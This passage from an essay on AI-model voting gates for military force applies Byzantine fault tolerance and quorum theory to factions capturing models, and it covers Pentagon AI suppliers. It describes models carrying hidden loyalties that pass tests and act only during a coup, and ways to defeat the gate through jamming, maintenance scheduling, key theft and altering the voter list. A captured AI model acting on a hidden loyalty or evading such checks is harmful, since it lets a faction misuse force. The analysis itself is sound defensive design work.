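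Further protection for the $40 million model would be wasted on this gate, because the faction would capture less expensive models instead. Raising the price of the cheapest model from $2 million to $4 million would add $2 million to the price of forcing an order through and the same amount to the price of blocking one. This gain is limited, because the faction can switch to other models. If the cheapest model became impossible to capture, the faction would replace it with the $20 million one and pay $40 million in total to force an order through. The price of blocking an order would rise to only $11 million.

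Raising k by one means a faction must capture one more model to force an order through and one fewer to block it, but the two costs change by different amounts. Requiring six approvals instead of five adds $20 million to the cost of forcing an order through, the price of the sixth-cheapest model. It also cuts the cost of blocking by $3 million, the price of the third-cheapest, to only $5 million. A faction will choose the cheapest route to power, and a high price for forcing orders through doesn't deter one that only needs to block them.

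The difficulty of capturing a model also depends on the faction. An executive at an AI company may be able to capture that company's model with almost no effort but have no access to any other. A head of state could threaten every domestic supplier but might have little influence over a foreign one. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier than either of them to steal keys. A designer therefore has to estimate how much effort each plausible faction would need to capture enough models, and use the lowest total. These totals assume that the faction must capture each model separately, which is false if one act can capture several.

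Each capture also risks exposing the plot. If that risk is an independent 10% per capture, a faction has about a 73% chance of remaining hidden after three captures and about a 59% chance after five. Discovery of a single capture might lead investigators to examine every other model, so a large k can deter a faction that has ample resources for all the captures.

### Captures that add up over time

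The table describes a single vote, but a gate might be in use for years. If a faction captures one model every three months, it will hold three models after nine months, which is enough to block orders at a five-of-seven gate and one more than the gate was designed to tolerate (f = 2). After fifteen months it will hold five and can force an order through.

Regularly restoring each model to a clean state makes the faction lose its earlier captures. If every model is restored at least once every five months, the faction never holds more than two at a time. With ten months between restorations, it can hold four, which is enough to block an order but not to force one through. A value for f therefore means little without the period it covers.

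Ostrovsky and Yung first worked out a theory of this in *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991). Earlier research on secure computation had limited the number of machines an attacker could corrupt during the whole life of a system. They instead gave the attacker a fixed number of "pebbles" to place on any machines in each round. The attacker completely controls any machine with a pebble on it. When the attacker moves a pebble elsewhere, the machine it left reboots from memory that nobody can alter. The attacker can eventually visit every machine, but can hold only a certain fraction of them in any one round. Ostrovsky and Yung proved that if this fraction is small enough, the network can keep its data correct and secret indefinitely. Machines must recover at least as fast as they are infected, or the attacker ends up controlling all of them, which Ostrovsky and Yung call "a hopeless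 case".

Restoring the machines is not enough, because an attacker can keep what it took from them. Ostrovsky and Yung considered a secret split among machines. An attacker who broke into one machine after another could collect enough old pieces to reconstruct the secret, so the machines must regularly replace their pieces and erase the old ones. A gate has the same problem with the keys that sign votes. A faction could steal one model's key, lose access when technicians restore that model, and then steal another's. It might never control more than one model at a time, but after five thefts it could forge all the approvals it needs, unless each restoration also cancels the old key.

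The recovery system that Castro and Liskov built for PBFT deals with this directly. Machines change their keys regularly and reject messages that use old ones. They also discard approvals that they have collected but that don't yet amount to a complete set. Otherwise an honest machine that collected approvals slowly could end up with more than f bad ones, each sent by a different machine while it was under attack. The system works if no more than f machines fail within a *window of vulnerability*:

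T<sub>v</sub> = 2T<sub>k</sub> + T<sub>r</sub>

T<sub>k</sub> is the longest time between key changes, and T<sub>r</sub> is the longest time between a machine's failure and its recovery. If a military changed its models' keys every week and never took more than 30 days to restore a captured model, a faction would have to make all its captures within a window of 44 days. In Castro and Liskov's system, the window could be a few minutes.

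The restorations follow a schedule because a compromised machine can appear to behave properly. A timer interrupts each machine and hands control to a small monitoring program in read-only memory. This program restarts the machine, checks its software against a stored fingerprint, and fetches a clean copy from the other machines if the software has changed. A separate security chip holds the machine's private signing key, so an attacker who controls the machine can use the key but cannot copy it. These protections assume that the attacker can't physically reach the hardware. The assumption is reasonable for a hacker on the internet, but a faction of generals may command the soldiers who guard the data center.

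A larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a clean copy of an AI model. Reloading the approved weights removes any changes made afterward. But if the supplier trained a hidden loyalty into the approved version, the fingerprint will still match, and technicians will reinstall the loyalty along with the model. Reloading may not keep out an outside attacker either. *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance* (2012), a study of computers that control power grids, points out that an attacker may take over a restored machine again through the same flaw. To reverse a capture, whoever restores the model has to find out how it happened or replace the model with one that does not share the weakness.

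Where restoration works, its frequency makes a large difference. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) models each machine as having some probability of compromise in every time step, independently of the others. Suppose a faction has a 2% chance per month of capturing each model. If nobody restores the models, the chance that it holds at least three of seven after five years, enough to block a five-of-seven gate, is about 97%. If technicians restore all seven every three months, the chance that it ever holds three in that period falls to about 11%, and with monthly restoration it falls below 2%. These figures assume that the faction attacks steadily and succeeds at random. If it instead prepared seven attacks and launched them all on the night of the coup, it would capture its models within hours, too quickly for any practical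 restoration schedule to stop it.

In Hammar and Stadler's design, a controller on each machine watches for signs of intrusion and orders a recovery when compromise seems likely enough, rather than on a fixed schedule. In tests with ten kinds of network intrusion, this kept the service available more of the time and cost less to run than existing approaches. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) attributes the advantage to speed, because the system can respond to an intrusion without waiting for a timer. But this helps only when a capture leaves traces. A break-in might set off an alarm, but a model that has been loyal to the faction since training need not behave unusually until the coup. A gate would therefore need scheduled checks as well as alarms, and those checks would have to test the model's behavior as well as its files.

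Checks also create an opportunity for a faction that wants to block an order. A model that is offline for inspection can't approve a rightful order, which has the same effect as a captured model refusing it. The smart grid study gives the rule that compromised machines and machines in recovery must not together exceed f. On a five-of-seven gate, a faction with one captured model could block an order on a night when two other models are offline. If one of its members draws up the maintenance schedule, the faction might be able to arrange such a night.

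Castro and Liskov reduce this danger by staggering recoveries and letting a machine keep taking part while it recovers. In their system, the other machines also reject recovery requests from any machine that recovered recently, so an attacker can't keep them busy with endless recoveries. A military could similarly keep a model in service during recovery by loading a checked copy on separate hardware before switching off the old one.

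Otherwise the gate needs spare models. Hammar and Stadler add one spare machine for each that may be in recovery at the same time, but each of their machines has a protected component that can fail only by crashing. An ordinary gate needs two spares for each absent model. With one model away, it needs at least nine models in total, with six approvals required, to keep the numbers for both blocking and splitting at three or more. The formula from He and Yu gives the same answer, since it requires n to exceed 3f plus twice the number of honest models whose votes are unavailable.

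He and Yu also propose that the tests justifying a group of AI models' threshold expire, typically after 30 days, and be cancelled immediately if any model's weights change. The tests measure how often models make mistakes, so a model with a hidden loyalty could pass them. The expiry date still helps against capture, because somebody must compare the models now voting with those that passed the tests. When the tests expire, the system either hands decisions to humans or raises the threshold to n − f. For a gate on force, the first option returns the decision to people who may belong to the faction. The second doesn't change a five-of-seven gate, since 7 − 2 is already five.

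## When does a gate on force need the three-times rule, and when is less enough?

Five-of-seven voting withstands two captured models. Three-of-five voting can do the same with two fewer models to build and guard, provided the faction cannot split the forces. Whether the faction can split them depends largely on who counts the votes.

### One counter and one order

Suppose a single device, the counter, controls the release of every armed drone in the capital. It puts one order to a vote, checks the signature on each reply, and releases the drones if at least k approvals arrive by a deadline. Assume for now that nobody can tamper with the counter and that every message arrives in time.

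This gate has to meet only two conditions. The f captured models must not be able to force an order through by themselves, so k must be at least f + 1. The honest models must be able to approve an order without the captured ones, so k can be at most n − f. Some k satisfies both as long as

f + 1 ≤ n − f, and therefore n ≥ 2f + 1.

To withstand one captured model, the gate needs three models, A, B and C, and must require two approvals. If the faction has captured A, a wrongful order gets only A's approval and fails, while a rightful one still passes with the approvals of B and C. A might sign both an approval and a refusal, but both would reach the same counting device, which can discard them. Even if two conflicting orders each collected two signatures, the device would reject the second if it has recorded releasing the first.

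### What brings the three-times rule back

A military might prefer to have each drone check the signatures, so there is no central device to attack. With three models, this lets the faction split the forces by capturing only A. B receives an order to hold position and signs it, C receives an order to return to base and signs that, and A signs both. The faction sends one order with its two signatures to half the drones and the other order with its two signatures to the rest, so every drone has the two valid approvals it needs.

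Adding a fourth model and requiring three approvals prevents this. Two conflicting orders would then need six approvals, but there can be at most five, three from the honest models and two from A.

| Gate | Captured to force through | Captured to block | Captured to split if each drone counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The split required several drones counting votes separately, two conflicting orders, and no chance to compare votes before acting. If any one of these is missing, 2f + 1 models can be enough, for example when a single counter tallies all the votes.

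If there is only one possible order, the faction can still send A's approval to some drones and withhold it from others. But a drone that has collected enough signatures can pass them to the rest, which can check them and join in. This works only if joining late is harmless. If drones without approval by midnight fly home, flying home is in effect a second order, and a captured model can split the drones by sending its approval to half of them just before midnight, too late for them to pass the signatures on.

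Comparing votes takes time, and *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) calculates how long. In its design, the voters approve something without waiting for a time limit, but whoever acts on the votes waits until the voters report a quiet period twice as long as the longest possible message delay.

Suppose messages between the three models take at most five seconds. At noon, B signs the order to hold and forwards it. Its signature and A's make a quorum of two. C receives the order by five seconds past. If C had already signed the order to return, B would receive that order by ten seconds past. If C had not, it won't sign it after receiving the order to hold. So if B receives no conflicting order in those ten seconds, no honest model has approved or will approve one. The drones act once two models each report ten seconds without a conflicting order, since at least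 one of the two must be honest.

The wait is useless if messages can take longer than five seconds. If a user has assumed too short a delay, Malkhi and colleagues let them reverse the affected decisions and assume a longer delay from then on. That may be acceptable for a ledger of payments, but nobody can reverse an airstrike.

*Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (2019) shows how much fault tolerance a group gives up to guard against messages that miss their deadline. For a group of n members to withstand t<sub>s</sub> captures when messages arrive on time and t<sub>a</sub> when they don't, t<sub>a</sub> + 2t<sub>s</sub> must be less than n. Seven models can withstand three captures when messages are on time, but then none when messages are late. If they settle for two, they can withstand two in both cases. A faction can cause delays by jamming, so the second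 arrangement seems much safer for drones that count their own votes, because jamming could then block an order but not split the forces.

Late messages can also defeat a single counter if orders expire. If A is captured and silent on the two-of-three gate, and jamming delays B's approval past the deadline, C's approval isn't enough. When up to u honest approvals may arrive too late, k can be at most n − f − u, and the gate needs n ≥ 2f + u + 1. He and Yu derive the same condition for AI agents whose votes may be unusable for any reason. If the faction can delay as many honest models as it has captured (u = f), the gate again needs at least 3f + 1 models, but k is lower. With four models and f = 1, a single counter would need two approvals, whereas drones that count for themselves need three, so a design for one situation is wrong for the other.

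### When the first vote settles nothing

The three-of-four gate prevents a split, but it doesn't guarantee a decision. If B and C sign the order to hold, D signs the order to return, and A signs nothing, neither order has three approvals and the models need another round.

The models can't just discard the first round and vote again, because A may have secretly signed the order to hold and shown the three signatures to one drone, which is already acting on them. If B, C and D then approved the order to return, the gate would have approved two conflicting orders, even though each honest model signed only one order per round.

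PBFT, the system by Castro and Liskov, solves this with a second vote, which Malkhi and colleagues describe in terms of locks. A model that receives a quorum of first votes for an order locks on that order and casts a second vote for it. No drone acts until a quorum has cast second votes. In later rounds, a locked model supports only its order, unless a quorum reports not being locked on it. If a drone has acted, a quorum must have locked on the order, and any other quorum shares at least one honest model with it. That model won't falsely report being unlocked, so the group can't move on to a conflicting order.

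The number of captures needed for a split, as calculated from k and n, therefore applies to a gate that votes once or keeps its locks from one round to the next. If a gate repeats failed votes without keeping its locks, fewer captures can split it.

### When a gate might need more than four times as many

*Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) gives a stricter rule, n ≥ 4f + 1, for servers that store unsigned data. Some of the servers may lie about what they hold, and nobody knows how long messages can take. A gate would face this problem if a drone asked a group of machines what it was currently authorized to do, instead of collecting votes itself.

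Suppose four machines, A, B, C and D, store this information, the faction has captured C, and each update or query must reach three of them. An update saying "defend the parliament" reaches A, B and C. A drone later queries B, C and D. B returns the update, D returns the old instruction to stay in the hangar, and C returns a false order to attack the parliament. The drone now has three different answers, each from one machine.

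With five machines and quorums of four, the update reaches A, B, C and D, and the drone asks B, C, D and E. At least two honest machines now give the update, and the drone ignores any answer that only one machine gives. In general, a reader needs f + 1 matching answers to know that at least one is honest. The overlap between the machines that stored the update and those that answer may also contain f liars, so it must have at least 2f + 1 members. Since quorums can have at most n − f members,

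2(n − f) − n ≥ 2f + 1, and therefore n ≥ 4f + 1.

*Masking quorums* is the name for quorums with this larger overlap, which hides the lies from the reader.

Signatures reduce the requirement to 3f + 1 machines. With four machines, the drone could reject the instruction C forged because its signature would be missing or wrong. B and D would both show genuine instructions, and the drone would follow the one with the later number. A gate should therefore sign its stored authorizations as well as the votes.

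In *Small Byzantine Quorum Systems*, Martin, Alvisi and Dahlin reduce the number of servers needed from 4f + 1 to 3f + 1 for unsigned data, and from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1 for signed data, by letting a writer send an update without waiting for servers to confirm it. Thirteen servers with signed data can then withstand six faults instead of four. But the network must eventually deliver every message, and the writer never learns when the update has taken effect, which a commander who has just withdrawn permission to fire would want to know. For networks that lose messages, the requirements return to 4f + 1 and 3f + 1.

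### Withstanding more captures for one aim than another

The formulas so far use one f for everything, but a military might fear a split more than a block, or the reverse. Let s be the number of captured models that a gate can withstand without a split, and b the number it can withstand without a block. The two conditions behind the 3f + 1 rule then become 2k − n ≥ s + 1 and k ≤ n − b. Using the largest permitted k gives

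2(n − b) − n ≥ s + 1, and therefore n ≥ s + 2b + 1.

If s and b both equal f, this is the usual 3f + 1. Tolerating blocking requires twice as many additional models, because lowering k by one shrinks the overlap by two.

A gate with seven models can withstand two captures without a split (s) and two without a block (b). If the designer raises s to four but keeps seven models, b falls to one. To withstand four captures without a split and two without a block, the gate needs nine models and seven approvals. To withstand two without a split and four without a block, it needs eleven models and seven approvals.

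With a single trusted counter, the designer can replace s with p, the number of captured models that must not be able to force an order through. The conditions k ≥ p + 1 and k ≤ n − b give n ≥ p + b + 1, so tolerating one more captured model requires one more model in total, whether the aim is to stop captured models from forcing an order through or from blocking one.

Malkhi and colleagues reach the same trade-off by distinguishing Byzantine members, who may do anything, from "alive-but-corrupt" members, who will cause conflicting decisions if they can but otherwise help the system work. If every step uses the same quorum size, their conditions reduce to s + 2b < n, where s is the number of corrupt members of both kinds and b is the number who might block a decision.

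They base the distinction on financial incentives. Someone who makes a payment system accept conflicting transactions may be able to spend the same money twice, but stopping the system usually gains them nothing and may forfeit fees. That reasoning fails for a coup, where a faction may gain by blocking orders. A gate designer who uses the formula therefore has to assume that any faction with more than b captured models will block orders whenever that helps it.

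Another feature of their design transfers better. The voters use one quorum size among themselves, but each recipient decides how many votes to wait for before acting. Suppose ten models use quorums of seven. A surveillance drone that also acts on seven votes is protected against conflicting orders if up to three models are captured, and those three can't block it. An armed drone could wait for nine votes, which protects it against conflicting orders if up to five models are captured, but then two could block it. A military could therefore use the same vote for both drones and require more votes for the armed one.

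*Multi-Threshold Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Momose and Ren, 2021) sets separate limits on how many faulty members a group can tolerate without conflicting decisions and without blocking, both when messages arrive on time and when they are late. One of its procedures prevents conflicting decisions with up to two thirds of members faulty if messages arrive on time, and tolerates up to one third in every other case. A reader's notes on the paper give a general condition of the same form as s + 2b < n, but here s is the tolerance for conflicts when messages are late and b is the tolerance for blocking when they are on time.

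If outsiders such as drones must be able to verify decisions, the notes also require the tolerances for conflicts and for blocking, both with punctual messages, to sum to less than n. Seven models that must withstand two captures without a block can then withstand up to four without a split when messages are on time, and two when they are late. The five-of-seven gate could therefore keep its usual protection under jamming and gain much more on a working network. With punctual messages and checks for conflicting votes, the faction would need to capture five models to split the forces, as many as it needs to force an order through.

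### The trusted counter

Using a single counter reduces the number of models needed by f, but it gives the faction one target that matters more than any model. A *trusted execution environment* only partly solves this. It is a protected area of a processor that is meant to run its program unaltered even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. *Mixed Fault Tolerance Protocols with Trusted Execution Environment* (2022) points out that while this protection holds, an adversary can't change how the program runs but may still disconnect it from the network. A counter inside such hardware might never approve a wrongful order, but the faction could still block every rightful one by cutting the counter's network cable.

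If a military installs several counters, they need a voting rule of their own, because a captured counter could tell some drones that an order passed and others that it failed. Without a dependable deadline, the counters need the three-times rule. Using several may still be worthwhile, because a counter is a small program that anyone can inspect line by line, unlike a large AI model. To withstand two captured models and one captured counter, a military could use five models and four counters. The counters would agree on which order to put to the vote and on the result, and a drone would obey any release signed by three counters. Seven models would protect against a split without any counters, but two more independent AI models might well be harder to obtain than four simple devices.

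Protected hardware beside each model could also hold its signing key and sign only one order per decision, so a captured model couldn't sign two conflicting orders. Those two orders would need 2k signatures in total, but the n models could produce only n. Any k above half of n would therefore prevent a split, and 2f + 1 models would be enough even if each drone counted signatures for itself. A faction with physical access to the devices could defeat this by extracting the keys or resetting the memory.

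### Signatures that nobody can forge

A stolen key lets a faction forge one model's approvals. If all the models used the same signature scheme, a faction that broke the mathematics behind it could forge every model's approvals, and no choice of k or n would prevent this.

This has become less hypothetical. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithm, so outsiders can't tell from the statement whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both. They described no immediate threat to the public and said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are newer schemes that should also resist quantum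 computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

A new gate should presumably start with those standards, but a scheme isn't safe just because it is post-quantum. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no system in use. According to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and anyone can verify it by checking that it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice. If a gate's signatures were open to such an attack, an attacker could forge approvals.

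Weapons make this harder to repair because they stay in service for a long time. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to switch to quantum-resistant cryptography faster, warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A drone whose chips can check only one kind of signature could be impossible to secure if someone broke that signature scheme. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that readiness now depends on being able to change algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them.

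A gate could also require two signatures on every approval, from schemes based on unrelated mathematics. The faction would have to break both schemes to forge a vote. Each message would be longer and take some extra computation, but this seems a small burden compared with adding another AI model.

### When no quorum forms

All of these rules assume that a failed vote does no harm. The system described by He and Yu abstains or escalates when too few agents approve, and does not treat the request as invalid. Malkhi and Reiter similarly let a reader return an empty answer when no value has enough support. A gate should also treat a failed vote as inconclusive. If an order to retake the parliament gets four of the five approvals it needs, that does not show the order is unlawful, and the commander should be able to submit it again.

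But drones can't return an empty answer. A drone already in the air must circle, land or fly home, and each of these has consequences. A faction can trigger the default, whatever it is, by capturing n − k + 1 models or by jamming enough of them. A designer should therefore treat the default as an order that the faction can give with fewer models than it would need to approve a new one. If the default is to return to base, a faction that has captured three models on a five-of-seven gate can withdraw the parliament's defenders whenever their authorization comes up for renewal. If the default is to continue the last approved mission, the faction can use the same three models to stop anyone from recalling drones it sent out under an earlier order.

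Holding fire is a reasonable default for drones that might attack a crowd, but a poor one for a battery that defends a city against missiles. Where inaction is as dangerous as action, an attacker should have to capture as many models to block the use of force as to trigger it. With seven models, requiring four approvals achieves this, because either aim then takes four captured models. The gate also needs a trusted counter or a dependable deadline. If each weapon counts votes for itself and can't wait to compare them with the others, one captured model can send different votes to different weapons, so that some fire and others don't.

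## How many independent participants are there, and who can change the list?

A gate with seven models has seven votes but may have far fewer independent participants, because a faction can capture every model in a capture group with a single act. Buying more models from a company that already supplies some would raise n without making capture harder.

Malkhi and Reiter allowed for this in their 1998 paper on quorums. The system's designer lists the sets of servers that could fail together, called *fail-prone sets*, and assumes that at any moment at least one of them contains all the faulty servers. Servers under one administrator might form such a set, and so might servers with identical hardware and software, since the same break-in could work on each. On a gate, these sets are the capture groups. The usual assumption that a faction captures up to f models is the special case in which every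 set of f models is a capture group.

### When a few groups contain every model

Suppose a single trusted counter tallies the votes, and every model belongs to at least one of two capture groups, X and Y. If a faction captures X and keeps its models silent, the other models must still be able to approve a rightful order. But those models all belong to Y, so whatever the value of k, a faction that captured Y instead could use the same votes to force a wrongful order through.

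If each drone counts votes for itself, the gate also fails when three groups, X, Y and Z, contain all the models. The models outside X must be able to approve an order on their own, and so must the models outside Y. Any model in both approvals is outside X and Y, so it must belong to Z. A faction that has captured Z can therefore get two conflicting orders approved by making Z's models sign both, without any honest model signing twice.

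For drones that look up unsigned instructions on a set of machines, four groups are enough to cause a failure. Suppose the four groups, W, X, Y and Z, together contain all the machines. An update may reach only the machines outside W, and a drone may later hear only from those outside X. The machines that both hold the update and answer the drone all belong to Y or Z. If the faction has captured Z, only machines in Y report the update, and the drone can't rule out that the faction has instead captured Y and forged it.

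| How the gate works | Condition on the capture groups | Suppliers needed to withstand the capture of one |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted counter handles one order at a time | No two groups contain all the models | 3 |
| Each drone counts votes, and orders can conflict | No three groups contain all the models | 4 |
| Drones look up unsigned instructions | No four groups contain all the machines | 5 |

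Malkhi and Reiter prove the condition for four groups and state the one for three without proof. The same reasoning gives the condition for two groups. In each case, a working rule exists whenever the condition holds. For signed orders, the rule is to pass an order once every model outside one of the capture groups has approved it. If the groups are all possible sets of f models, the three conditions reduce to n > 2f, n > 3f and n > 4f.

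A rule based on groups need not require a fixed number of approvals, k. *Federated Byzantine Quorum Systems* (García-Pérez and Gotsman, 2018) gives an example with four servers, in which an attacker might capture either server 2 alone or servers 3 and 4 together. The quorums include {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. Two approvals are therefore enough if they come from servers 1 and 2, but three approvals from servers 2, 3 and 4 are not.

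The example works because server 1 belongs to every quorum and the designer has assumed that nobody can capture it. If the designer has overlooked a way to capture it, server 1 is a capture group too. Three groups then contain all four servers, and no rule can prevent a split. The designer can use the mathematics to check a list of capture groups, but not to find groups missing from it.

Malkhi and Reiter also worry that publishing the list would show an attacker which servers to attack. They describe a version that hides the list from the servers' users and needs at least 5f servers, but they doubt that hiding it is secure in any formal sense. Hiding it would help even less against a faction of officials, because they may have signed the supplier contracts themselves.

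### Seven models from three suppliers

Suppose three companies supply the seven models on a five-of-seven gate. Alder supplies three, Birch two and Cedar two. Each company is a capture group.

| Suppliers the faction captures | Votes it holds | Can it force an order through? | Can it block one? | Can it split the forces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch or Cedar | 2 | no | no | no |
| Alder | 3 | no | yes | yes |
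| Birch and Cedar | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Alder and either of the others | 5 | yes | yes | yes |

Alder alone can block any order, because the other two companies have only four votes between them. With the votes of either company, it can force an order through. If each drone counts votes for itself, Alder can also split the forces by having its models sign two conflicting orders. If Birch's models honestly sign one order and Cedar's models honestly sign the other, both orders get enough votes.

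Treating these models as independent would make the gate look much safer than it is. Suppose a faction has a 5% chance of capturing any given model. If all seven models were independent, its chance of forcing an order through would be about 1 in 166,000, and its chance of blocking one would be about 0.4%. If it instead has a 5% chance of capturing each company, along with all of that company's models, its chance of forcing an order through rises to about 1 in 205, and its chance of blocking one rises to about 5%.

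With a single trusted counter, requiring four approvals instead of five repairs the gate. Alder's three models can't force an order through, and the other companies' four models can approve one without Alder. The gate then withstands the capture of any one supplier. The lower threshold also means that Birch and Cedar together could now force an order through.

If each drone counts the votes itself, no value of k fixes the gate. Capturing a supplier captures all g of its models at once, so the three-times rule requires n ≥ 3g + 1, and the largest supplier must provide less than a third of the models. With three suppliers, the largest always provides at least a third, however many models each one supplies, so at least four are needed to withstand the capture of one.

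Four suppliers are enough if the gate counts them properly. If each supplies one model, the gate can require three approvals out of four, and if each supplies two, it can require six out of eight. But if the four supply three, two, one and one, the largest supplier has more than a third of the seven models, and a plain count of votes fails.

Malkhi and Reiter solve this by treating each group as a single participant. With four suppliers, an order would need approval from three, however many models each has. A supplier's vote might require all or most of its models to agree. Extra models from one supplier would still help if a machine broke down or somebody tampered with one copy, but they would not give that supplier more influence. A gate on which each drone counts votes would need seven suppliers to withstand the capture of two.

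Models can be grouped by more than their supplier, and different kinds of group can overlap. Suppose four companies supply one model each, but two of the models run in the same company's data centers. Whoever controls those data centers may be able to alter both models or forge both votes. The four models then fall into three groups, the pair with a shared host and each of the other two alone, so the shared host cancels the benefit of having a fourth supplier.

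### Who supplies the US military

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to deploy AI on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

The eight companies provide fewer than eight independent voters. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle are large cloud hosts, and a developer whose model runs on one of their clouds shares a capture group with the host. NVIDIA is best known for its chips, which many AI developers use. Mergers can also reduce independence. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, notes that SpaceX now includes xAI, which makes the Grok models. If both companies had supplied models to a gate, the merger would have removed an independent participant without changing n.

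The models in everyday use come from fewer companies. On August 31, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, which until then had offered only Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Under Secretary Emil Michael said in September that, on classified systems, users of Maven, a military data platform run by Palantir, had moved from Anthropic's Claude to newer versions of ChatGPT and to Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Personnel use these models for work such as drafting documents and analyzing intelligence, and the models do not vote on the use of force.

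If the Pentagon built a gate from Google, OpenAI and xAI models, three suppliers would be enough for a two-of-three rule with one trusted counter. Drones that count votes for themselves would need four. The original plan for GenAI.mil included a fourth supplier, as officials said in December 2025 that Claude would join the other three. Reflection, a newer company, might fill that place if its models are good enough and it doesn't build them on a competitor's. A model adapted from another company's base model may inherit any loyalty hidden in the original, so adding it to the list may not add an independent participant.

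Google, OpenAI and xAI develop their models separately, but the GenAI.mil portal offers all three. Someone who controls the portal might be able to change what all three models read or what users see in reply. Maven's operator may have similar power over the models there. If each model's vote is signed by protected hardware that the portal can't reach, the portal's operator can't forge the vote. The operator could still withhold votes or show every model the same false file.

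The host may also matter more than the developer once a model is in service. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes evidence, which the Pentagon did not rebut, that Anthropic hands a finished Claude model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and that cloud providers and the Pentagon test it before use. After that, Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. An Anthropic executive who wanted to capture a deployed Claude would therefore have to act before delivery or wait for the next version. Staff at the host or the Pentagon might have opportunities every day.

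### One buyer for every model

All these companies also have the same customer, the Pentagon. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

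Customers can have ordinary reasons to want a model that refuses less. An intelligence analyst can't do much with a model that refuses to discuss weapons. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But a model on a gate is useful only if it will refuse a wrongful order. If one customer can get every supplier to train its models not to refuse such orders, that customer is a capture group containing all the models. The gate then fails even the weakest of the three conditions, no matter how many suppliers it has.

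Forethought's advice to use several independent developers protects against a disloyal developer much better than against a disloyal ministry. Szabo's *Quorum Systems* recommends that designers first decide which coalitions must not be able to disrupt a system, and that they trust only groups whose members have a reason not to collude. Companies that compete for the same contracts have good reason to expose each other's hidden loyalties, but they all have reason to please the ministry, which is their customer. To protect against the ministry, somebody else, such as the courts or the legislature, would have to buy and run some of the models.

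### How a faction can win by changing the list

The analysis so far assumes a fixed list of voters. But somebody has to be able to change the list, because companies fail, models become obsolete, and investigators may discover that a faction has captured a model.

Suppose a faction holds three of the seven models. It can't force an order through while the gate requires five approvals. But suppose it also persuades the office that keeps the list to expel three honest models that keep refusing the faction's orders. Four models remain, too few to give five approvals, so somebody has to set a new threshold. The standard threshold for four models is three, which the faction can meet on its own.

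Many rules would make this change automatically. The table shows what happens if the gate always requires more than two-thirds of the models on the list to agree.

| Models on the list | Approvals required | Models the faction holds | Can it force an order through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 3 | no |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | no |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | no |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | yes |

The first two expulsions appear harmless because the faction still can't pass anything on its own. Each new threshold also matches the textbook formula. For four models, that formula assumes that at most one is captured, and the expulsions have made that assumption false even though the faction hasn't captured any more models.

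Replacing models is quicker than expelling them. If the faction can substitute captured models for two honest ones, it holds five of seven and doesn't need a new threshold. It could also add captured models. Two would be enough if the gate still required five approvals, but if it still required more than two-thirds, the faction would have to add six, giving it nine of thirteen.

Updates raise the same problem, because an update to a deployed AI model may be a new model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't patch a Claude model the way companies patch ordinary software, and must train a new one to replace it. A gate should therefore treat each new version as a new member. If it takes new versions from several suppliers on the same day, and one contractor tests them all, that contractor may be able to let in several captured models at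 once.

### The removal of Anthropic

The United States has already removed a major AI supplier from its military systems during a dispute over what the models could be used for. The case shows how quickly officials can change the list of suppliers and how courts respond, although it involved no gate and no model had refused an order.

Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful uses. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and warned that he might otherwise exclude it as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, the president told every federal agency to stop using its products, and some agencies began cutting off access the same day.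 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on March 3, and days later the Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Claude.

The Pentagon's argument was about control. In a memo supporting the designation, Michael wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the company had sought a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the military it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the restrictions. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the designation on similar grounds, arguing that a company may criticize the government or decline its business,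 but that the military faces real uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

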